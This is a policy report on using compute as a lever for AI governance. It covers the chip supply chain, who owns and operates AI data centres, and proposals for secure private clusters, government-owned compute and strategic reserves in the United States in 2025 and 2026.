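# Secure Data Centres and Domestic Chip Production as Tools of AI Governance: Options, Costs and Evidence

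## Why computing power gives leverage over AI, and who has it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on very large amounts of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models. Most compute comes from specialised chips. Companies install these by the thousand in data centres, which are industrial buildings that hold servers, cooling plant and electrical equipment. *Training* produces a model by processing enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs its tasks well. These numbers are called the *model weights*, and a thief who copies them has the whole model. *Inference* means running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software.

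Governments were already subsidising chip production, restricting exports of advanced chips and paying for access to computing outside the big technology companies when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) set out the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Newer proposals go further and would have states secure the data centres that hold the best models, own or reserve part of the compute, and make advanced chips domestically. These proposals act on different parts of a long supply chain.

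### From chip design to power supply

Engineers first design an AI chip as a set of files. They decide what circuits the chip needs, simulate them and describe the physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The American company Nvidia leads in chip design. By late 2025 it accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped, and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest.

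Most of these companies own no factory, so they send their design files to a *fab*, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch the pattern into the material underneath. They repeat this cycle layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. The best AI processors need *leading-edge chips*, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them.

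To make an AI chip, manufacturers must combine the processor from a finished wafer with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. *Advanced packaging*, a separate factory step after the fab, joins the processor and memory into one working unit, usually by placing them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries very dense wiring between them. TSMC dominates this step as well.

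Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging for AI chips from late 2024 into early 2025, followed by a shortage of memory that suppliers and customers expect to last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers spent on components. The same four firms used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. An extra fab in 2024 or 2025 would therefore have increased the supply of wafers, the least scarce of the three inputs, although wafers are likely to become scarcer as AI chips move to newer processes.

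Assemblers mount the packaged chips in servers, and data centre operators connect the servers with high-speed networks. The industry measures very large data centres by the power their equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about half a million chips.

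Data centres have to secure electricity locally, and no single firm dominates its supply as TSMC dominates chip fabrication. A project waits for permits, a grid connection or its own generators, and expensive chips earn nothing in the meantime. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat *time to power*, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, as the main influence on where companies build.

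### Why compute can be governed

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are intangible, and once published they spread at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

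The larger a data centre is, the easier it is to detect. A cluster that can train a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, a building that may cover several football fields, and a power supply to match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for detection at about 10 MW, or some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It cites an image classifier that identified every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite pictures and missed every one below it. Large sites need cooling towers or big water-cooled plants, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure rests on one analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000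 chips going undetected if their owners tried to conceal them.

Finding a data centre also reveals little about what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues concede that learning this requires the owner to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which reduces those customers' privacy.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rivalrous because capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. A government can therefore allocate or withhold compute, which it cannot easily do with a published method.

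Quantifiability is, in principle, the most straightforward of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, so a regulator can estimate what a given cluster could train. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but in practice the developers supply that figure themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking such numbers in any of them. Meters built into the chips might provide one. Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them.

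The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, since a rule that binds TSMC, ASML or the three memory makers reaches almost every advanced AI chip in the world. New firms find it hard to enter the market, and existing ones cannot expand quickly. These conditions are not permanent, and Ansari warns that the period in which so few manufacturers matter may last about as long as it takes to develop the monitoring hardware.

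Controlling computing power gives less leverage once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model low on detectability, and running a single copy takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it. A state that controls every large cluster on its territory loses much of its advantage if an intruder copies the weights and takes them elsewhere. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military systems, may never need a large cluster, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Sastry and the eighteen co-authors also differ widely over which uses of this leverage would be desirable, and they list the concentration of power among its risks.

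### Securing, owning and making

Securing data centres is the policy tool for preventing the theft of model weights. A *secure data centre* is designed to protect models from theft, tampering and sabotage by capable attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this protection on a five-level scale. The highest level, *Security Level 5* (SL5), means security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Plans for very secure sites often involve an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. These security measures do not change who owns the compute.

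Owning or reserving computing capacity changes who decides how the chips are used. *Government-controlled compute* is computing power that a state owns or has a contractual right to use and direct. *Public compute* is computing power that government pays for and offers to researchers, small firms or public bodies. The two can overlap, but a ministry may fund computing time for universities without the right to redirect the machines in an emergency.

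Domestic chip production comes much earlier in the supply chain. The American share of the world's chip fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Congress responded with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States. A new plant protects a country against interruptions abroad, at least for the production steps the plant performs. It gives the government no control over who gets the chips unless the subsidy comes with conditions.

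### Four kinds of control

Arguments about "sovereign" compute often conflate owning chips, operating them, having legal authority over them, and being able to cut off their supply. Different parties can hold these powers over the chips in a single data centre.

The owner of AI chips can sell them and decides who may rent them, but need not be the one who uses them. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as its user.

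An operator runs the machines day to day, and can see which customers are using them and disconnect any of those customers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a technical tutorial, distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to observe a system, decide what it should do and carry out that decision). A government that owns a cluster but relies on a foreign company's engineers and software to run it has substantial legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty.

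Legal authority comes mainly from two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own companies wherever they work, and both the United States and China have laws that require their firms to hand over data stored abroad. A data centre in Germany run by an American cloud company is therefore subject to both German and American law.

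*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among the projects that sources described as serving AI. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. These estimates are rough, because they use investment value as a proxy for computing capacity and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. The researchers also caution that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim, which depends on company cooperation and existing treaties.

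A government can cut off supply without owning a site or having a presence there. American export controls ended Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei now relies on a separate, weaker supply chain to make its chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that the company will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But cutting off supply affects future deliveries and does little about chips already installed, which is why Richardson and colleagues see American operators abroad as a complement to export controls. Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

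### Who has the compute

The United States hosts far more AI computing power than any other country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its share of the world's high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5%. The American figure comes from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025, in which China was second with 15%. In October 2026 Epoch AI published newer estimates, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Because the methods differ, the lower numbers don't show that either country's share has declined. For Europe, the Carnegie figure of less than 5% remains the most useful. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one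 site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equal to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%, which accounts for much of the gap between China's share by ownership and its 10% share by location.

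The companies that develop the most capable models often rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
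| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, probably used more compute than any other developer but owned very little of it. Google DeepMind cannot draw on much of Google's computing hardware, which serves cloud customers and Google's own products. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that wants to influence the leading models through their hardware would therefore often have to deal with a company that rents the hardware to the developer and serves many other customers.

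These shares could shift quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the previous twelve months. If a country or company stopped buying for two years, its share of the world total would fall by more than 80%.

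## The case for private data centres with security conditions

Private companies already own most AI chips, so some proposals would let them keep the clusters and have the government offer help with power, land and permits in exchange for better security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, set out a detailed version in early 2025 in the policy paper that ends its series *Compute in America*.

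### Why companies protect their models too little

The argument starts from the fact that a stolen model costs far less to run than it cost to train. The developer would lose a valuable asset, so it has reason to guard against theft, but much of the damage would fall on other people. A hostile state could turn the model against the public or use it to modernise its armed forces. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

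Competition makes the shortfall worse. According to IFP, the leading developers are racing each other, and a company that paid for protection against China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind rivals that did not. Each company might accept strict security if all the others had to as well, but none has a reason to go first. Even a willing company would struggle alone, because private firms generally lack the expertise to keep out the most sophisticated attackers and need help from the intelligence agencies.

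IFP bases its claim that companies underinvest on a 2024 RAND report, which concluded that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". IFP offers less support for its claim about the race, and doesn't estimate how long strong security would delay a developer. The size of the incentive needed depends on that delay. A small incentive would be enough if the delay is short, but companies might refuse even a generous offer if it is long.

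This reasoning does not favour a bargain over a law that binds every developer equally. But a bargain does suit IFP's other aim of having the largest clusters built in the United States, where American intelligence agencies can best protect them. When IFP wrote, Gulf states were courting AI companies with cheap fuel and sovereign wealth. US security rules that only added to costs could have made those offers more attractive.

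### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposes that the federal government create *Special Compute Zones*, regions where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW each. At half a million chips per gigawatt, a 5 GW cluster would hold about 2.5 million chips, roughly 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster operating in early 2025. The zones would eventually total tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

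Training clusters can be far from the people who use the finished models, so planners could put the zones wherever power is easiest to build. IFP suggests federal land where local authorities have little say, existing nuclear sites, retiring coal plants that already have heavy electrical equipment, and areas with good geothermal resources. In its 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, IFP argued that concentrating construction in a few regions would reduce the number of parties that have to agree. It would also let several projects share the cost of energy infrastructure.

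The government's side of the bargain begins with faster permits. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects that use federal land or money, which can take years. IFP would have agencies exempt low-impact steps such as design work and early purchases of materials. It also proposes using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers to secure supplies for national defence. One clause allows lending under that Act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks this might let agencies waive environmental reviews and, if necessary, override state and local zoning. This is the legally riskiest part of the plan. IFP acknowledges that Defense Production Act projects have so far gone through environmental review, and that federal regulations require it.

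The same Act lets the president order suppliers to fill defence-related contracts first. IFP proposes using this power to prioritise the zones' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, which have backlogs of several years.

The third kind of help is finance. Investors hesitate to fund small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants because their costs are hard to predict. IFP cites NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small reactor design, which had agreed to sell 26% of a planned plant's output to a group of utilities in Utah. When interest rates and material prices rose, NuScale asked the buyers to take 80% of the output at a price about 50% higher. The buyers declined, and the deal collapsed. IFP wants the government to carry some of this risk, for example through federal loans that pay out in stages as a project reaches milestones.

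In return, the builders, operators and users of the clusters would have to invest enough in staff, hardware, network and supply-chain security to defend against the most sophisticated attackers. As a baseline, IFP lists existing federal standards, including the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors and the strictest requirements for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. It concedes that these standards are incomplete and poorly targeted for AI data centres facing such attackers, the threat covered by RAND's Security Level 5.

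Government agencies would therefore have to supply part of the protection. IFP proposes that they help design secure sites, screen employees, track equipment shipments and test the data centres with the most advanced known attack methods. It also calls for research into hardware that resists physical tampering. In its response to the White House, IFP also proposed a pilot project for a single highly secure data centre.

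The government would make the duties binding by writing them into the terms of its assistance. Companies that took CHIPS Act money, for example, had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the conditions. A loan or subsidy gives the government this leverage only while it can still withhold or reclaim money. Leases of federal land can last for decades, so they are well suited to security conditions.

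### What the government has asked of its tenants

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden issued an executive order that came close to IFP's bargain. It opened federal land to AI data centres, required them to run on clean energy and set some initial security requirements. IFP thought the clean-energy rule impractical in the short term and the security requirements too weak, and urged the incoming Trump administration to issue a new order that fixed both.

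President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, revoked the Biden order, including its security requirements. It directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews and to offer federal sites. A data centre project can qualify for help by adding more than 100 MW of electrical load or by committing at least $500 million, and neither route includes a duty to protect model weights. The administration thus adopted much of the government support that IFP had proposed, but without the security conditions that companies were supposed to meet in return.

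The Energy Department chose four of its sites the same month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited companies to build data centres there along with new power generation, but announced no standard for protecting the models inside. Any requirement to protect them would have to come from the terms for each site. The sites have long histories of nuclear work. Their large areas of guarded federal land might make it easier to keep intruders out, but would do little against remote hackers or dishonest employees.

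The Department of the Army set out more detailed terms in a request for proposals, which offered land for commercial data centres at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, which summarised what appears to be the same request, bidders had to plan for at least 100 MW of generation on site, and for enough power to run the completed data centre within five years of signing the lease. They also had to submit a security plan covering cyberattacks, physical intrusion and the supply chain. The plan could address the theft of model weights, but the consultancy does not mention any requirement that it do so, or any class of attacker that it must withstand.

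In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data centre operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The companies would finance, build and run the sites at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army expected Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and Dugway in fiscal year 2029. Its announcement contains no conditions on model security or power. The selections opened exclusive negotiations over the final terms, so the leases could still include such conditions. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) puts the leases at 50 years, so any conditions in them would bind the tenants for decades.

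The Army made a wider offer in November 2026, covering land at nine bases in nine states, again including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. This time it gave priority to power generation. It prefers bids that combine generation with a data centre and is open to bids for generation alone, but it rules out any data centre without a power plant, according to Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension. If the public grid fails, the tenant must restore electricity within an hour and sustain it for at least 14 days, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Cook also reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to run for at least three months without outside supplies, which helps to explain why the Army wants power plants.

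In its November offer, the Army prefers secure data centres but does not require them. Its first choice is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the intelligence agencies' construction standard for Top Secret work, according to *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), a report from J News Network, a small local outlet. The Army's second choice is large commercial facilities for AI and scientific computing, with a target for energy efficiency, so a bidder can still compete with an ordinary commercial data centre. The construction standard, which governs the rooms and buildings where people handle secrets, would help to protect a model inside. But a campus built for classified work would probably serve government customers, while companies went on training their leading models elsewhere.

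The data centres on Air Force land will mainly support commercial customers, and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The Pentagon has separate plans for computing power that it would control itself.

The Army's terms almost reverse the exchange IFP proposed. IFP wanted the government to help companies obtain power in return for securing their models. The Army offers land and wants the companies to supply the power, including backup power for the base. This may suit a base that needs protection from blackouts, but it does little about the underinvestment in security that justified IFP's proposal.

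### Whether companies need the help

A company that can get power without federal help has little reason to accept federal security duties. It can buy private land, install its own gas turbines and skip the wait for a grid connection. If it uses no federal land or money, it can often avoid federal environmental review too. IFP itself provides some evidence for this objection, describing developers in Oregon who built their own power source rather than wait for the local utility to study their request. Combined-cycle gas plants, a common and efficient type, can take as little as three years to build.

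Companies can also afford to pay extra for power. IFP estimates that a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while the electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by around 5%. The companies with the most money to spend on private power include those that develop the most capable models, so the bargain could fail to cover the models that most need protection.

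Building on federal land triggers environmental review that a private site might avoid. Part of the faster permitting in a Special Compute Zone would therefore only remove an obstacle created by choosing federal land.

Proponents reply that companies cannot so easily supply their own power. The largest maker of gas turbines, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030 when IFP wrote, and new transmission lines took ten years on average. A gas plant may need close to 20 years to pay for itself, but AI chips last about four, so the plant's owner risks being left with a plant it no longer wants. Most of the big technology companies had also promised to cut their emissions. The government could ease each of these problems by giving zone projects priority for turbines, sharing the risk of new technology and speeding up permits.

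The reply is strongest on turbines, since buyers cannot get to the front of the queue with money alone. But in the short run, a priority order gives one customer a turbine by taking it from another. The point about emissions holds only as long as companies keep their promises. The government's leverage will shrink if manufacturers expand or new kinds of power plant become cheap.

Public hostility to data centres may be making federal land more attractive to developers, because local authorities have little control over it. Cook reports that a University of Pennsylvania poll in August 2026 found that roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area, a sharp rise in about four months. But building on federal land also faces opposition, and the group Veterans for Public Lands has called for a pause on data centre construction on public land.

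Companies still want the sites. Carlyle and CyrusOne competed for the Army's land, and SB Energy has proposed a 10 GW campus on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, according to J News Network. That is twice the minimum size of one of IFP's clusters. This demand suggests that the government could ask for more than it has so far. Bids for the Army's nine-base offer, due by 18 January 2027, should give some indication, because they will show whether companies choose to propose the hardened campuses the Army prefers.

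### Warner's bills as the mandatory alternative

Congress could impose duties on every company instead of offering the bargain. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a package of AI bills in July 2026 that takes this approach, although the package leaves model security almost entirely to voluntary measures.

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, this access would include the model weights and the software needed to run them. The bill covers models based on their capabilities and sets no fixed threshold of training compute. A company that withheld access could face a fine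 of at least $100,000 a day. A June 2026 executive order had already set up similar testing, but made it voluntary.

The NSA could share guidance but could not block a release or order a company to fix a problem. The bill would also do little to stop thieves from copying the weights before or after the test, and if developers had to hand over copies, the government would have more places to guard. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes an advisory committee that would recommend best practices for protecting models and laboratories. Government agencies would develop others for protecting the AI supply chain from foreign adversaries, and a pilot programme would share intelligence about threats. None of these measures would require a company to meet a security standard, so the competitive pressure that IFP describes would remain.

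A companion bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would require every data centre with a power demand of 25 MW or more to report its electricity use, water use and backup power. Federal agencies would publish the results. Knowing or seriously misleading failures to report could bring penalties of up to $100,000 a day. According to King & Spalding, the published details would include backup capacity and the fuel stored on site. Neighbours have good reasons to want this information, but it could also help someone planning sabotage.

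The companion bill also uses a tax incentive, which IFP's plan does not. Companies can currently deduct much of the cost of data centre equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it, a benefit called bonus depreciation. Warner would deny this to AI data centres that fail to earn a high rating for environmental design. The bill doesn't tie the tax break to security, but Congress could add a security standard, which would reach companies that build on private land with their own power. Another bill in the package would weaken the environmental condition by suspending bonus depreciation for equipment in AI data centres for five years, and would spend the revenue on helping workers.

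King & Spalding thought in July that the two bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. In late September, Warner tried to move a separate measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties on a broader AI safety law had stalled by the same week.

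## The case for computing power under government control

Most of the data centres planned for military land will serve commercial customers, but some officials and companies think the government also needs computing power under its own control. They argue that the best AI models now matter for cyber defence, intelligence and military planning. A state that depends on a supplier's spare capacity may be unable to run those models when it needs them most.

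A government can secure this control by buying chips and installing them in its own buildings, paying for capacity that a company must keep available, or having contractors run separate data centres approved for secret work. American plans in 2026 included all three and sometimes combined them.

### The shortage at the intelligence agencies

The best evidence for the argument comes from the American spy agencies, which ran short of modern chips in 2026. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, which had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. These chips need a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling. The newest versions of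 ChatGPT required them, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies struggled to test or use those versions on classified networks.

The agencies could not solve this by renting ordinary cloud capacity. Their classified networks never connect to the public internet, and the data centres that host them are physically separate from commercial ones and follow stricter security rules. A cloud company cannot quickly convert a commercial site to classified use. The agencies could move some problems to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

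The $9 billion needed approval from Congress, but the administration moved $800 million at once by reprogramming, or shifting money that Congress had already granted for something else. Even if Congress had approved the full sum immediately, the shortage would not have ended quickly, because Amazon and the other providers would first have had to build data centres that could power and cool the new chips.

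The agencies were short of chips partly because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years. A government that owns its data centres must also plan and pay ahead, so the episode supports early, steady spending more than ownership. More chips alone would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, which needed a separate agreement before it could use OpenAI's models on any hardware.

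### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" is the largest American plan for government-owned compute. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for hardened data centres, built simultaneously at several sites, and a first fleet of AI supercomputers to go inside them. The buildings would be accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, secure spaces where officials handle the most closely held intelligence. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government as well as the armed forces.

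Press accounts give different totals for the plan, but these can be reconciled with the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The overview lists $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in three budget lines. Two would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks.

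| Budget line | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense (the AI Arsenal) | $29.5 billion |
| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
| Operations and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

The $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion are therefore parts of the $46 billion, and adding them to it would count them twice. Isler, an analyst at a company that helps technology vendors sell to the government, calls the $46 billion a "multi-year" investment in *A $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The Department of War requested the whole sum for fiscal 2027, so the label probably refers to how long the Pentagon could take to spend it. Isler counted $58.5 billion for AI in the entire defence request, and Sovereign AI Infrastructure made up nearly four-fifths of that.

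The Department of War argues that the plan would improve efficiency as well as security. Parts of the Pentagon have bought clusters of AI chips separately, as needs arose, which the department calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". One large buyer could negotiate better prices and avoid duplication. The plan would create a central core for training models, regional centres near military commands in the United States and abroad, and small data centres in containers that troops could take into the field.

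Part of the $46 billion would go to facilities that contractors own and operate. "Sovereign" in the title therefore covers some facilities where the government would own neither the building nor the chips.

### A reserve modelled on oil

OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026, four days after the report of the spy agencies' shortage. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked them to work with the administration to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that would let the government run the most advanced models whenever national security required it.

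Lehane compared strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a stock of crude oil that the United States created after the Arab oil embargo of the 1970s and can release when supplies fail. Strategic compute would similarly protect agencies from shortages and foreign pressure. New models appear every few months, but data centres take much longer to build, so Lehane argued that the government had to secure future capacity now.

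Lehane conceded that oil and compute differ. Oil keeps for decades underground, but an AI chip lasts about four years and newer chips outclass it even sooner. The chips in a reserve would therefore need constant replacement, which would add a great deal to the cost. Lehane seems to accept this, since he asked for compute that is "refreshable" and for a solution that goes beyond a single funding request.

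A reserve of chips also loses value if nobody uses it. The government could put the machines to everyday work and interrupt that work in an emergency, but then it would have to decide in advance which users to displace. Or it could pay a cloud company for the right to take over part of the company's capacity at short notice. This would cost less than a dedicated data centre, but it would not suit secret work unless the company had already built a site approved for it.

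Lehane did not choose between these approaches, and he gave no size, cost or owner for the reserve. His main example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security work in 2025. The laboratory could adopt the model quickly because the machine was already there. But Venado belongs to the government, so the example supports keeping compute on hand but is weak evidence about how well a company-owned reserve would work.

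OpenAI would profit from its own recommendation, because it sells models that would run on the reserved chips. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its newest models needed Grace Blackwell chips, whereas Mythos, a model from its rival Anthropic, could also run on the previous generation. The shortage in classified data centres therefore put OpenAI at a disadvantage in selling to the spy agencies. The independent reporting on the shortage supports Lehane's claim that agencies lacked compute, but it does not show how large a reserve they need, which is what a seller has most reason to exaggerate.

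### Classified data centres run by contractors

Contractors already host most of the intelligence agencies' classified AI work. The contractor pays for the chips and the building and employs the staff who run them. The government sets the security rules, checks that the site meets them and pays for what it uses. Staff need security clearances, and the machines serve only approved customers.

Amazon has the largest published plan of this kind. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal agencies, adding nearly 1.3 GW of capacity, enough for roughly 650,000 current chips. Amazon intended to spread the capacity across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its service for sensitive but unclassified data, so only part of it would be available for classified work. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is pursuing the same market with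 Leidos, a large defence contractor.

Amazon's figures also imply a price of roughly $38 billion per gigawatt, if all of the $50 billion goes on the new capacity. At that price, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal would pay for a little under 0.8 GW, or somewhat less if hardened buildings cost more than Amazon's. That would be large for a government facility, but less than a sixth the size of the smallest training cluster in the Institute for Progress's plan.

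Amazon's planned $50 billion investment doesn't depend on a vote in Congress, so it is less exposed to budget disputes than the AI Arsenal. But Amazon expects agencies to pay for the capacity, and it could delay the data centres or offer them to other customers if the agencies' budgets fell short. Until a site opens, the government's assurance that it will have the compute depends on the strength of its contract.

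### Whether renting would be cheaper

Critics of government ownership can point out that a cloud company makes better use of its chips. Most of a chip's cost is its purchase price, so it costs almost the same whether it is busy or idle, and a chip used half the time costs roughly twice as much per hour of work as one used constantly. A cloud company can sell idle hours to other customers and move older chips to less demanding ones when new chips arrive. An agency with its own data centre has fewer ways to use idle hours, and it has to find the money for new chips every few years.

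Much of this advantage disappears for classified work, because a Top Secret data centre cannot sell its unused capacity to ordinary businesses and the government pays for it through higher prices. The useful comparison is then between a classified site the government owns and one a contractor builds for it. A contractor may buy chips on better terms and has more experience of running them, but it needs a profit and usually pays more to borrow than the Treasury does. The Department of War argues that central ownership would cost less than its present scattered purchases, but it has not published a comparison with renting.

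Proponents of government compute also argue that low rental prices don't help if suppliers have no capacity available. AI companies were short of chips in 2026, and Anthropic at times rationed access to its Claude models during peak hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A government that shares capacity with commercial customers could have to compete with them for it during a crisis, when a cyberattack might increase everyone's demand at once.

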